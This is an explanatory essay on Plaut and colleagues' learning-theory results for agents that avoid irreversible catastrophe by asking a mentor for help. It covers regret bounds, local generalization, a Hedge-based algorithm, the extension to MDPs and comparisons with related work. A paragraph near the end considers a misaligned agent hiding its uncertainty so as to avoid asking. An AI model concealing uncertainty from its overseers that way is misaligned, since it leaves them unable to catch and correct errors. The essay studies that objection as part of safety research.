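Suppose a program screens X-rays with a doctor as its mentor. At each of T steps, it receives an input, such as the measurements of a spot, and either ignores the spot, refers the patient for a biopsy or asks the doctor. If it asks, it learns what the doctor would do, and the doctor's action counts as its own for that step.

The payoff of an action is again its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of surviving the run, even if the risks at different steps are not independent. The agent never observes a payoff. Someone who ignores a spot may later hear that the patient fell ill, but not whether the risk had been 1% or 0.01%. The mentor's answers are the agent's only feedback. Payoffs measure only safety, but Plaut and colleagues show in their sequel that algorithms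 with this kind of guarantee also earn high reward in MDPs.

Earlier versions of the paper define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The published version, like the slides that Plaut and colleagues presented at ICML, subtracts the logarithms of these chances instead:

regret = log(mentor's chance of survival) − log(agent's chance of survival).

Under the new definition, a regret of 0.01 means the agent is about 99% as likely to survive as its mentor. The change in definition matters when the mentor is mediocre. A mentor who runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps has only a 0.0045% chance of surviving them all. An agent certain to cause a catastrophe would therefore have a regret of just 0.000045 under the old definition, but has infinite regret under the new one.

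The logarithm also requires that the mentor's payoff never fall below some positive minimum. Plaut and colleagues think a mentor in a high-stakes application should almost always be safe, and that perhaps nobody should build the application without one.

Both chances of survival are for the inputs that the agent actually meets. The comparison therefore takes earlier errors as given, as Cohen and Hutter's guarantee on value does. An earlier error adds to the regret only if the payoff of the mistaken action already included the later danger.

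### From 3 mm to 3.1 mm

Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and let μ(x, y) be the payoff of action y for that input. Local generalization requires a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ and at every step,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Both payoffs on the left are for the same input x. Their difference is what the agent loses, or gains, if it borrows the mentor's answer for x′.

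Suppose two spots differ only in size and L is 0.01 per millimeter. If the doctor ignored a 3 mm spot, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk, compared with whatever the doctor would have done about it.

The assumption fails if danger begins abruptly. Suppose that ignoring a spot is harmless up to 3 mm and carries a 5% risk above that, and that the doctor safely refers every larger spot. Borrowing the answer for 3 mm then adds 5 percentage points of risk at 3.1 mm, which requires an L of at least 0.5. At 3.001 mm it requires an L of at least 50, and no finite L is enough for every size. Plaut and colleagues reply that the two spots are not really similar, and that a better encoding of the X-rays would place them far apart. The agent does not need to know this encoding, only how far a new input is from the nearest stored one.

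However, whoever supplies these distances must already know roughly where the danger begins. Plaut and colleagues consider detecting unfamiliar inputs more tractable than constructing a full encoding, but acknowledge that it is far from trivial. Researchers have developed many methods for detecting inputs unlike a system's training data, but it is an open question whether the distances these methods use satisfy local generalization.

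A more common assumption, Lipschitz continuity, implies local generalization if the mentor always takes the best action. Lipschitz continuity means that the payoff of any fixed action changes by at most L times the distance between inputs. Suppose the doctor ignores spots of 3 mm and refers those of 3.1 mm. Between the two sizes, the payoff of each action changes by at most 0.1L. Ignoring the spot is at least as good as referring it at 3 mm, so it is at most 0.2L worse at 3.1 mm. Local generalization therefore holds with a constant of 2L.

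This argument does not work for a mentor who makes errors, but such a mentor may still satisfy local generalization directly if the errors are consistent across similar cases. A doctor who is equally lax about all small spots satisfies it, because replacing one lax answer with another changes nothing. A careful doctor with a single unexplained lapse at exactly 3 mm does not, because the agent could repeat the lapse for every similar spot.

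### A thousand unrelated sections

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove this with an environment that has two actions and random inputs between 0 and 1. They divide the range into f equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which action is right there. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section, but it falls toward the middle as steeply as L allows, to a minimum of 1 − L/(2f). Because the two payoffs are equal at every edge, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

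Suppose L is 1, the mentor is always safe, the run has a million steps, there are 1,000 sections, and the agent asks 251 questions. Even if it never asks twice in the same section, it has no answer for 749 of them. About 749,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent has to guess each time, so it takes the wrong action about 374,500 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 4,000, but these risks add up to about 94. The agent's chance of survival is therefore about e^(−94), which has forty zeros after the decimal point.

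That figure follows the rough calculation Plaut and colleagues use to introduce their proof. The proof uses more cautious constants and shows that, except in extremely unlikely runs, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 0.3%.

This agent could have saved itself with 1,000 well-placed questions, or one for every thousand steps. But a worst-case guarantee must hold for any number of sections, including one chosen to suit the number of questions the agent will ask. With few sections, the agent can ask in all of them. With a million, wrong actions are so nearly harmless that an agent that never asks has about an 88% chance of survival. The worst number lies in between. If the agent asks Q questions on average, Plaut and colleagues set f to about √(QT), which is far more than Q but far less than T when questions are rare. The worst-case regret is then at least of the order of

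L√(T/(Q + 1)).

If Q is sublinear in T, this grows without limit, and the agent's worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero. In the worst case, then, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The theorem applies to every algorithm, including Bayesian agents. With 1,000 sections, there are 2^1000 equally plausible mentors. Cohen and colleagues' limit on how many questions their imitator asks grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of plausible mentors, so it would allow the imitator to ask a question at every step for longer than any real run would last. Plaut and colleagues know of no comparable negative result in the Bayesian literature.

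### How complicated the mentor may be

The mentor's policy in this environment is impossible to learn because the mentor's actions follow no pattern from one section to the next. A positive result therefore requires limiting the class of policies the mentor might follow, and learning theory has two standard measures for this.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Suppose the doctor refers every spot above a certain size and ignores the rest. The class of all such threshold policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold policy refers a 2 mm spot and ignores a 4 mm one. If the doctor refers all spots within some range of sizes, the dimension is 2. In the impossibility proof, if one input is taken from each section, those inputs can receive any combination of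 actions. The VC dimension is therefore f, which grows without limit as the run gets longer.

The Littlestone dimension is the number of errors that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary picks an input, waits for the learner's guess and declares it wrong. It can continue as long as some policy in the class fits all its answers so far. For threshold policies, the number of errors is unlimited. If sizes range from 0 to 10 mm, the adversary starts at 5 mm. If the learner says "refer", the adversary answers "ignore", so the threshold must be higher, and it tries 7.5 mm next. If the learner says "ignore", the adversary answers "refer" and tries 2.5 mm next. The learner is wrong every time, and the adversary can continue forever because each answer only halves the range of possible thresholds, which leaves another size to try within it.

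The adversary succeeds by choosing inputs ever closer to the threshold. The smoothness assumption prevents this. The adversary can choose only the probability distribution from which each input is drawn, and that distribution can make no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as the uniform distribution would. If σ is 0.1, an input has at most a 1% chance of falling within any given thousandth of the range.

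In standard online learning, the agent sees the correct action after every step and only has to keep its average loss low. It can achieve sublinear regret if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result under either of the same conditions. They conclude that any policy class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with such risk, given a mentor and local generalization.

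Without local generalization, even a very simple class is too hard to learn safely. Suppose the doctor refers only the spots in one of 1,000 equal size ranges, and any action that differs from the doctor's is fatal. An agent that can ask 251 questions has about a 25% chance of finding that range. If it fails, a spot from the range will almost certainly turn up, and the agent can't recognize it. Plaut and colleagues show that the chance of survival goes to zero when the number of ranges grows suitably with the length of the run. The VC dimension here is 2 and the inputs are uniformly random, so the other assumptions hold.

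### Hedge and a check for precedents

The agent in the positive result combines a standard learning algorithm called Hedge with a rule for asking about unfamiliar inputs. Hedge needs a finite list of policies, so the designer first replaces the policy class, which may be infinite, with a list that contains a close match for each of its members. Every policy on the list starts with a weight of 1. For an environment with two actions, the agent does the following at each step:

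1. With probability p, it asks the mentor, however familiar the input is. It multiplies the weight of every policy that would have acted differently by e^(−η), a number slightly below 1, and picks a policy that agrees with the answer.
2. If it has not asked, it draws a policy at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
3. It looks up the action that this policy proposes. Among its stored answers, it finds the nearest input for which the mentor took that same action.
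4. If this input is more than a distance r away, or if there is none, it asks the mentor (unless it has just done so) and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the screening program has stored "ignore" for a 3 mm spot and "refer" for a 4 mm spot, r is 0.2 mm, and a 3.1 mm spot comes in. If the policy it draws selects "ignore", the nearest precedent for that action is 0.1 mm away, so the program ignores the spot. If the policy selects "refer", the nearest precedent is 0.9 mm away, so the program asks for help. It may therefore ask about a spot that closely resembles one it has already seen, because familiarity depends on the action as well as the input.

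The algorithm needs both parts. Hedge alone would make few errors, but any one of them could be fatal. An agent that only copied the nearest stored answer would never make a large error, but it might make a small one at every step. With L at 1 and a million steps, it would need an r of 0.000001 to keep the total loss below 1, and it might then have to ask about nearly every input.

### More mistakes, less harm

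A mistake occurs when the policy picked by Hedge proposes an action other than the mentor's. The expected number of mistakes exceeds the number that the best policy on the list would make by at most (ln N)/p², where N is the number of policies listed. This bound grows only with the logarithm of N because each question that exposes an error shared by many policies reduces all their weights at once, while the policy closest to the mentor's loses little weight.

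If the agent acts on a mistake, the check for precedents has already found an input within distance r for which the mentor took the same action. By local generalization, the agent's action is at most Lr worse than the mentor's. These losses therefore add up to at most Lr times the number of mistakes. If the mentor is always safe and Lr is small, this sum is almost the same as the regret.

The table applies the proof's constants to a case with a VC dimension of 10, L = 1, inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a mentor who is always safe.

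| Steps | Distance limit r | Mistakes, at most | Regret, at most | Chance of survival, at least | Steps with a question, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 13,000 | 1.3 | 27% | 13% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 176,000 | 0.18 | 84% | 3.4% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00000001 | 2.2 million | 0.022 | 98% | 1.0% |

The number of mistakes keeps growing, but the loss from each one shrinks faster than the number grows. The guarantee is weak for a million steps, though the agent may do much better than the bound.

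Most of the questions in the table are the random ones from step 1. Stored inputs can be very close together, as the 3.1 mm spot shows, so a bounded input space doesn't by itself limit the number of remaining questions. Plaut and colleagues therefore divide these questions into two kinds. If Hedge's proposal was wrong, the question counts as one of the mistakes, whose number is already limited. If the proposal was right, the input must be more than r from every stored input of this kind with the same action. Only so many inputs that far apart fit into a bounded space, which limits the number of these questions for each action.

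Let n be the number of features that describe an input, d the VC or Littlestone dimension, μ₀ the mentor's lowest possible payoff and D the greatest distance between any two inputs in the run. In general, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(dL/(σμ₀)) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ), with Dⁿ averaged over runs.

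The agent does not need to know L or σ. With more than two actions, it runs one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the mentor would take it, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions. Unlike the bound of Maillard and colleagues, the regret bound does not get worse when some actions are as bad as possible. An action can be certain to cause a catastrophe, as long as the mentor doesn't take it for a similar input.

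The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behavior cannot depend on them, and a single run satisfies the regret bound for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. For example, one set might describe the risk of a missed cancer and another the risk of a fatal biopsy, and the designer would not have to tell the agent about either.

### Features and horizons

The weakness of these rates is their dependence on n. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor Dⁿ, they give the following values.

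| Features n | Regret after a million steps | Questions in a million steps | Steps until regret falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 10^42 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 966,000 | 10^402 |

The factor Dⁿ makes this worse. With ten features that each range from 0 to 1, D can be as large as √10, so Dⁿ can reach 100,000. In a summary for lay readers, Plaut and colleagues describe their conditions as mild, which is fair for a program that uses one or two measurements. But an X-ray image has thousands of pixels. With that many inputs, the bound limits the agent's questions only over horizons that no real system will reach, unless someone finds a much shorter description of the image that still satisfies local generalization.

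The designer also has to fix T in advance, because p, η and r all depend on it. Plaut and colleagues write that the standard doubling trick removes this requirement. The agent plans for a short run and, whenever it reaches the end, starts again with a plan for a run twice as long. This seems to weaken the guarantee. If the mentor is always safe, any risk the agent has already taken stays in the total, so the regret of a continuing run can't shrink toward zero. The designer can keep the total small by making the first plan long, but can't bring it to zero.

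### Threshold policies against an adversary

In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues don't need to assume smoothness. Their second algorithm handles threshold policies even if an adversary picks every input, although such policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary can still force endless mistakes by choosing inputs closer and closer to the threshold. But the agent always has an answer for a very similar input there, so under local generalization each mistake does almost no harm.

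The algorithm divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval that contains an input, and reuses the answer for later inputs there. After using an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again where necessary. Only an interval that contains a threshold can cause mistakes. Each split halves the possible loss from a mistake, so the total loss around one threshold is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the loss allowed in the first interval.

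Suppose the agent runs for a million steps, L is 1, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the mentor is always safe. The designer could start with intervals of about 1/31,600 and split each after 32 uses. The agent then has at least a 99% chance of survival and asks at most about 158,000 questions. This guarantee is much higher than the 27% in the first table, but it applies to a much simpler kind of mentor. The algorithm also needs direct access to the encoding of the inputs. Plaut and colleagues present it only to show that some policies are learnable in their model but not in standard online learning. They leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary chooses the inputs.

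### How far this is from Bayes' rule

Hedge's weights resemble a posterior over mentor policies. Suppose a Bayesian agent believes that the mentor follows one of the policies on the list but slips with probability q at each question. After each answer, the agent multiplies the probability of each policy that disagrees with the answer by q and that of each policy that agrees by 1 − q, then rescales. This is exactly Hedge's update if q/(1 − q) equals e^(−η). In the example with a million steps, η is about 0.007 and q is 49.8%, so Hedge learns like a Bayesian agent that starts with equal probabilities and expects its mentor to slip almost half the time. Hedge's random draw in step 2 is then a form of posterior sampling.

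The mentor in the theorem never slips, so this belief would be badly wrong. A Bayesian agent that knew this would discard a policy after a single disagreement. That would be risky with an approximate list, though, because even the policy closest to the mentor's may occasionally disagree with it. Hedge also doesn't need its weights to be correct probabilities. Its bound on mistakes, relative to the best policy on the list, holds for any sequence of inputs.

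Plaut and colleagues' agent and Cohen and colleagues' imitator both keep weights for possible mentor policies, and neither has a model of how its actions affect the world. They ask for help for different reasons. Suppose a spot is unlike anything the program has seen, and every plausible policy would ignore it. The imitator would ignore the spot because its policies all lead to the same action. The agent would ask for help because it has never seen the doctor ignore a similar spot. This protects the agent when all the policies on its list are wrong in the same way about unfamiliar inputs.

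The guarantee still assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy belongs to the class from which the designer makes the list. Suppose that even the best policy on the list disagrees with the doctor about 1% of the spots. In the example with a million steps, this allows up to 10,000 additional mistakes. The check for precedents still limits the loss from each one to 0.0001, because it relies only on stored answers and local generalization, so the bound on the regret rises by 1. Over a billion steps it would rise by 10, so the guarantee no longer holds, but no single mistake does much harm. By contrast, an agent with a prior over worlds that excludes the true one can become almost certain that a fatal action is safe.

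The agent's safety therefore depends mainly on its measure of distance. If two situations look alike to the agent but require different actions, it may act on a precedent that doesn't apply, and no part of the algorithm would detect the error. The agent therefore needs to know which differences between situations matter. This is a form of prior knowledge, though a smaller demand than a Bayesian agent's need for a prior that includes something close to the true world. The agent also starts with a policy class. When Plaut and colleagues contrast their work with other research on safe reinforcement learning, they describe their agent as having no prior knowledge, which is true only of the payoffs.

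### Ten to the fifty-sixth policies

The computation is still unmanageable without a posterior over worlds. For a VC dimension of d, the list may need up to (41/ε)^d policies, where ε is the largest share of uniformly random inputs on which a policy may differ from its match on the list. In the example with one feature and a million steps, ε is 0.0001. With d at 10, the bound is 410,000^10, or about 10^56 policies. After each random question, the agent has to compare every policy on the list with the mentor's answer, which would take about 4 × 10^39 years for a list of that size at a billion policies per second. The corresponding list for a Littlestone dimension of 10 may need about 10^54 policies.

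The size of the list has little effect on the regret bound, which depends only on the logarithm of that size, about 129 in this example. Threshold policies have a VC dimension of 1, so a list of 410,000 is enough, and a computer can update that many weights almost instantly. Updating the weights is harder for the more complicated mentors for whom a general method would be useful.

Plaut and colleagues call the running time "hefty" and note that it excludes the time needed to construct the list. They are optimistic about a remedy from standard online learning, where researchers have replaced such lists with an optimization procedure that the agent calls a few times per step. Nobody has yet shown that this remedy works when the agent sees the correct action only if it asks.

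## From avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, 2025 to 2026

The 2024 guarantee by Plaut and colleagues covers only survival, and it compares the agent with its mentor in the situations the agent meets, even if an earlier error led there. Their paper therefore left open whether an agent can keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear in a multichain MDP, where some states may be unreachable from others, if nobody ever resets the environment.

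Plaut and colleagues answer yes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which they first posted in February 2025 under another title and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Their mentor follows a fixed policy, always taking the same action in the same state. The agent never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. The proof consists of three reductions. Each turns any method for solving one problem into a method for solving a harder one, with a formula for how much of the guarantee still holds.

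### Learning from a sample of the answers

The first reduction starts from the easiest version of the problem, in which a state arrives, a learner picks an action, and the learner then always finds out what the mentor would have done. Nothing is dangerous, and the aim is to make few mistakes. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with Littlestone dimension d, some learner makes at most d mistakes, however long the run. If the class has VC dimension d and the states are smooth, the limit on mistakes is on the order of d log T + 1/σ.

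To limit its questions, the agent asks at each step with probability k/T, or about k times in a run of T steps. The learner sees only the steps on which the agent asked. Because the agent asks at random and picks its action before it hears the answer, these steps are a fair sample of the whole run. If the learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the agent's expected number of mistakes in T steps is at most (T/k) × R(k).

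Suppose the class has Littlestone dimension 3 and the agent asks questions at about 31,600 randomly chosen steps out of a million. The learner makes at most three mistakes on those steps. Over the whole run, the agent makes at most about 95 mistakes on average.

The proof needs realizability here. Without it, the usual limit on a learner's excess mistakes grows like √T, so each mistake would have to cause a loss of less than 1/√T to keep the total loss small. With two features, checking for precedents at such short distances could take more than T questions.

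### Two memories

The second reduction adds the 2024 paper's check for precedents, with a distance limit of ε. The agent now keeps two memories, one of answers to the random questions, which train the learner, and one of answers about unfamiliar states, which serve as precedents.

Oddly, when a random question comes up in a familiar state, the algorithm has the agent take the action it had already chosen, even if the mentor has just named a different one. A designer would presumably want the agent to obey the mentor, and the proof seems to allow this as long as the agent records what it would have done without the answer.

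As before, the total loss is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove this both for the logarithms used in 2024 and for a plain sum of the differences in payoff, which they describe as the "total amount of irreversible damage". The next step uses the plain sum, which doesn't require a minimum payoff.

The new agent asks the mentor fewer questions than the old one but is slightly less safe. With one feature and a million steps, and ignoring constants, the 2024 rates give 100,000 questions and a regret of 0.01. The new rates give about 31,600 questions and total damage of 0.03.

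### Payoffs that have nothing to do with danger

The third reduction shows that any agent with a small enough bound on total damage also has low regret in an MDP. It requires no change to the algorithm.

As in 2024, a single run satisfies the damage bound for every set of payoffs that obeys local generalization, and the payoffs need not describe danger. Plaut and colleagues now define a payoff as the chance that an action leads to a chosen set of states. The set might contain every state in which the lever machine still works, or every state in which it is warm, and it can differ from step to step. If the transition probabilities obey a version of local generalization, all these payoffs obey local generalization, so the damage bound applies to them.

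Let R now stand for the bound on total damage. The proof compares where the agent and the mentor are likely to be, in three steps:

1. Both start in the same state, so at first every set of states is equally likely for both.
2. At each later step, the gap between their chances of being in a set can grow only by as much as the agent's action makes some set less likely than the mentor's action would have, starting from the agent's own state.
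3. These increases, added up over the run, are the total damage for a suitable choice of payoffs, so they can't exceed R.

At every step of the run, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is therefore within R of the mentor's. For example, if R is 0.01 and the mentor's machine would have a 99% chance of still working at step 500,000, the agent's machine has at least a 98% chance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so on average, being in different states reduces the agent's reward by at most R per step and T × R in total.

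This is why the damage must be subconstant. A damage bound that grows like √T would be good enough in most of online learning, but multiplied by T it would be too large to guarantee anything.

### Being in the wrong place and doing the wrong thing

The proof splits the regret into two parts, using the reward the mentor would earn at each step in the state the agent has reached. State-based regret is the mentor's reward in the mentor's own states minus the reward the mentor would earn in the agent's states. Action-based regret is the reward the mentor would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent earns there. The two parts add up to the ordinary regret because the mentor's reward in the agent's states cancels.

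The table shows three errors in a run of 1,000 steps. The mentor takes the door to Heaven in the first case, always pulls the red lever in the second, and always pulls the green one in the third. Pulling the red lever on a fragile machine earns nothing.

| The agent's error | State-based regret | Action-based regret |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the door to Hell at step 1 | 999 | 0 |
| It pulls green once on a sturdy machine | 0 | ½ |
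| It pulls red at step 500 on a fragile machine | 250 | ½ |

In the doors example, all the loss is in the state-based part. The action-based part is zero because the robot earns nothing in the room whichever door it picks, and nothing in Hell whatever it does there. By the action-based measure, a robot in Hell therefore appears to perform faultlessly.

The action-based part is at most the number of mistakes, because each mistake loses at most 1 in immediate reward. The state-based part is at most T × R. Suppose the robot takes the wrong door with probability δ. If the payoff at the first step is the chance of reaching Heaven, the mentor's payoff is 1 and the robot's is 1 − δ, so δ can be at most R. The expected regret is δ(T − 1), which is almost exactly what the bound allows when δ equals R. The factor of T is therefore necessary, because an error at the first step can lose the reward from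 every later step.

Plaut and colleagues believe this way of splitting regret is new. Earlier methods usually estimate the long-term value of each state or action. Here both parts contain only immediate rewards, and long-term effects are reflected in the states the agent reaches, so the agent never plans. It avoids traps without knowing what lies beyond them, because it rarely departs from the mentor and does so only when it has already seen a very similar situation.

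### Working out the rate

The designer has two numbers to choose, k and ε. More random questions mean fewer mistakes, and a shorter distance limit makes each mistake cheaper, but both use up the mentor's time. With one feature, the paper sets k to T^(3/4) and ε to T^(−1/2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rest follows:

| Quantity | Order | A million steps | A trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
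| Random questions | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 1 billion |
| Mistakes | T^(1/4) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Damage per mistake | T^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Total damage | T^(−1/4) | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Regret in the MDP | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 1 billion |

The regret for a million steps is about 3% of the highest possible reward. This regret could come from small losses spread over the run or from a 3% chance of falling into a trap at the start, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two. Most people would accept the small losses, but a 3% chance of a trap would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

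The proof's constants weaken the guarantee further. If the mentor follows a threshold policy, with L = 1 and σ = 0.1, they allow regret of up to 89% of the maximum reward after a million steps, 22% after a billion and 5% after a trillion. The agent may do far better, but even in this simple case, the guarantee becomes useful only for very long runs.

With n features, regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the exponent approaches 1 as n rises. The next table applies this rate to a run of a million steps, again without constants, logarithms or the factor for the size of the state space. In the table, the share of reward lost equals the share of steps on which the agent asks a question.

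| Features n | Distance limit ε | Steps with a question | Length of run at which this share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% | 10^404 |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large. This is because covering a space with many dimensions takes many precedents. To keep their number below T, the designer has to accept more distant precedents. With 100 features, the agent may borrow an answer from a state 0.87 away, so local generalization gives almost no guarantee about the borrowed action unless L is very small.

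### A fallen tree in the road

The new version of local generalization is a stronger assumption than the 2024 version, which only required a borrowed action to be nearly as safe as the mentor's. The new one requires the action to lead to nearly the same next states. If the agent takes the mentor's action from a similar state, the probability of landing in any set of next states may change by at most L times the distance between the two states.

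Suppose a driver passes a fallen tree on the left if the car is left of the center line and on the right otherwise, and both ways are equally safe. For a car almost exactly on the line, the two actions lead to opposite sides of the road, so no finite L satisfies the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, even though the borrowed action would do no harm.

The condition is this strict because the third reduction has to work for every reward function, including one that gives reward only on the left side of the road. The agent sees no rewards, so it can't know that the side makes no difference. As with the X-rays, a better encoding would help, but the designer would already have to know where the driver's choice changes.

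Smoothness also means something different in an MDP, because it constrains the environment's transitions instead of an adversary. The transitions must spread the agent widely enough that no small set of states becomes too likely, where a reference distribution determines what counts as small. A broken machine that stays in the same state forever violates this if the reference distribution is uniform over infinitely many states. The theorem allows other reference distributions, including one that gives the broken state some weight, but the designer needs to know the distribution to draw up the list of policies. The alternative to assuming smoothness is to assume a finite Littlestone dimension, which rules out even simple threshold policies.

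These conditions fit an environment with some noise and a mentor whose choices have effects that change gradually. They are a worse fit for machines with exact movements and sharp decisions, including many of the machines people worry about.

### As good as the mentor, and no better

The abstract says that the agent learns "both safely and effectively", but how effective it is depends on the mentor. The agent's chance of being in any set of states is within R of the mentor's, whether those states are unusually good or unusually bad. When it is in the same state as the mentor, it takes a different action only by mistake. The proof therefore limits how far the agent's reward can rise above the mentor's as well as how far it can fall below. In long runs, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's from above or below.

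In this respect, the agent is more like the 2021 imitator than like Kosoy's agent. If the mentor always pulls the green lever on a sturdy machine, the agent will earn only ½ per step and never learn what the red lever does. It also takes on the mentor's failings. If the mentor ends up in a trap half the time, the agent will end up in one about half the time and still have almost no regret.

The same closeness gives a guarantee against disasters that nobody has listed. If the mentor would end the run in a ruined state with probability p, the agent does so with probability at most p + R, however "ruined" is defined. This bound is much easier to use than the imitator's bound for rare events, which required an astronomically small p. But it is never lower than R, so if R is 3%, the agent's risk is only guaranteed to be below about 3%, even if the mentor's is one in a million.

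### Three routes to low regret with traps

Plaut and colleagues describe their theorem as, to their knowledge, the first no-regret guarantee for multichain MDPs. That claim is too broad. In 2019, Kosoy proved a bound for a finite list of finite MDPs with traps, and Maillard and colleagues claimed sublinear regret in a large class of multichain MDPs in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*. The longer version of the claim in the 2026 abstract, which specifies an "unknown, unbounded, and high-stakes environment without resets", is easier to defend because Kosoy's environment is one of N known candidates and the bound of Maillard and colleagues becomes linear in the worst case.

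In the table, T is the length of the run, except in Kosoy's result, where it is the horizon 1/(1 − γ). All rates omit constants and logarithmic factors other than log T.

| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Infinitely many allowed | Finitely many | Finitely many |
| Help | A mentor shows an action | An advisor acts for the agent | Trial runs of policies the agent picks |
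| Posterior | None over worlds; weights on mentor policies | Over N worlds, each paired with an advisor | None |
| Regret | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(3/4) | √T, but linear in the worst case |
| Requests for help | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(1/4) | log T, but linear in the worst case |
| Can the agent surpass its mentor? | No | Yes | It has no mentor, and can find policies that its helper doesn't know |

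With one feature, the first two agents have the same rate of regret, but Kosoy's asks the mentor for help far less often. Over a million steps, the rates give about 32 delegations for her agent and about 31,600 questions for the other. Her agent can learn about many states from one answer because each of its hypotheses describes a whole world.

The 2026 agent needs no model of the world, and its environment can have more states than it will ever visit, but it learns only about states near those it has asked about. Neither bound is better in every case. A designer who can write down a short list of possible worlds should prefer Kosoy's bound. Without such a list, the designer has to rely on the 2026 bound and hope that the number of relevant features is small.

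### What "self-sufficient" means

Within a single run, the agent asks fewer questions about unfamiliar states as precedents accumulate, but it asks random questions with the same probability at every step. In a run of a million steps with one feature, that probability is 3%, and it is lower only if the agent plans for a longer run. The paper describes its agent as becoming self-sufficient, and Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes this as gradual, but this is only partly true within a single run.

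How often agents ask for help affects how many of them one person could supervise. Plaut hopes that agents that ask for help themselves will make it practical for one human to supervise many systems. If an answer takes as long as a step, one mentor could serve about 30 agents that each ask on 3% of steps. With ten features, the rate is 53%, so the mentor could serve only one.

The agent must also know the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues again suggest the doubling trick, but it seems even more doubtful here than in the 2024 model. If the agent has a 1% chance of entering a trap during its first plan, it loses on average 1% of the reward the mentor would go on to earn, so its regret grows linearly with the length of the run.

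### Distances, hidden facts and old records

The largest practical limitation is that the theorem requires exact distances between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they call building one a major open problem. Small errors of scale would do limited harm. If the agent never underestimates a distance by more than half, its losses at most double, and if it overestimates distances, it asks the mentor more often than necessary. The dangerous error is still to mistake a completely new situation for a familiar one, and in an MDP the consequences may last for the rest of the run.

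Total observability, the assumption that the agent sees everything relevant about the present state, fails in a similar way. Suppose a patient's allergy is missing from the record. Two patients whom the doctor would treat differently then look identical to the agent, so the distance between them is zero and the agent would follow the precedent with full confidence. If the mentor knows about the allergy, the mentor's policy also depends on something the agent can't see, so the assumption about that policy fails too.

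That assumption requires a known class of policies, and the paper's concrete algorithm needs a list that approximates the class even more finely than in 2024. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the list could contain about 10^76 policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The lack of earlier data may be the easiest limit to relax. The agent starts with no precedents, so it has to get them all by asking the mentor. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set would remove the need to cover the whole space with questions and could improve the bounds significantly. A hospital, for example, already has thousands of X-rays labeled with doctors' decisions. These would help only with similar cases, and the agent would still need the mentor for the others.

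Plaut sees the theorem as support for a general design, in which an agent mostly follows a standard learning method and asks for help when a situation is unlike those it knows. He doesn't intend the algorithm itself for deployment. The theorem shows that this design can work in principle, even where an error is permanent. But any real system would have an unreliable measure of distance, and the theorem gives little evidence about whether the design would work with one.

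He also answers the objection that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He says his approach is meant to be part of the training that makes an agent aligned, not a monitor for catching one that has other plans. He argues that an agent unsure of its objective has a reason to ask, and offers the theorem's setting as a concrete example. The example supports this less than he suggests, because the theorem's agent asks only because its rule requires it to, and nothing in the model gives it an incentive to ask or to refrain. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would produce an agent that follows the rule.

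### When nobody is there to ask

In his agenda, Plaut calls dependence on a mentor perhaps the most important limitation, since the framework does not work without one. The 2026 paper suggests that an agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. Liaw and Plaut developed a version of this idea in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026.

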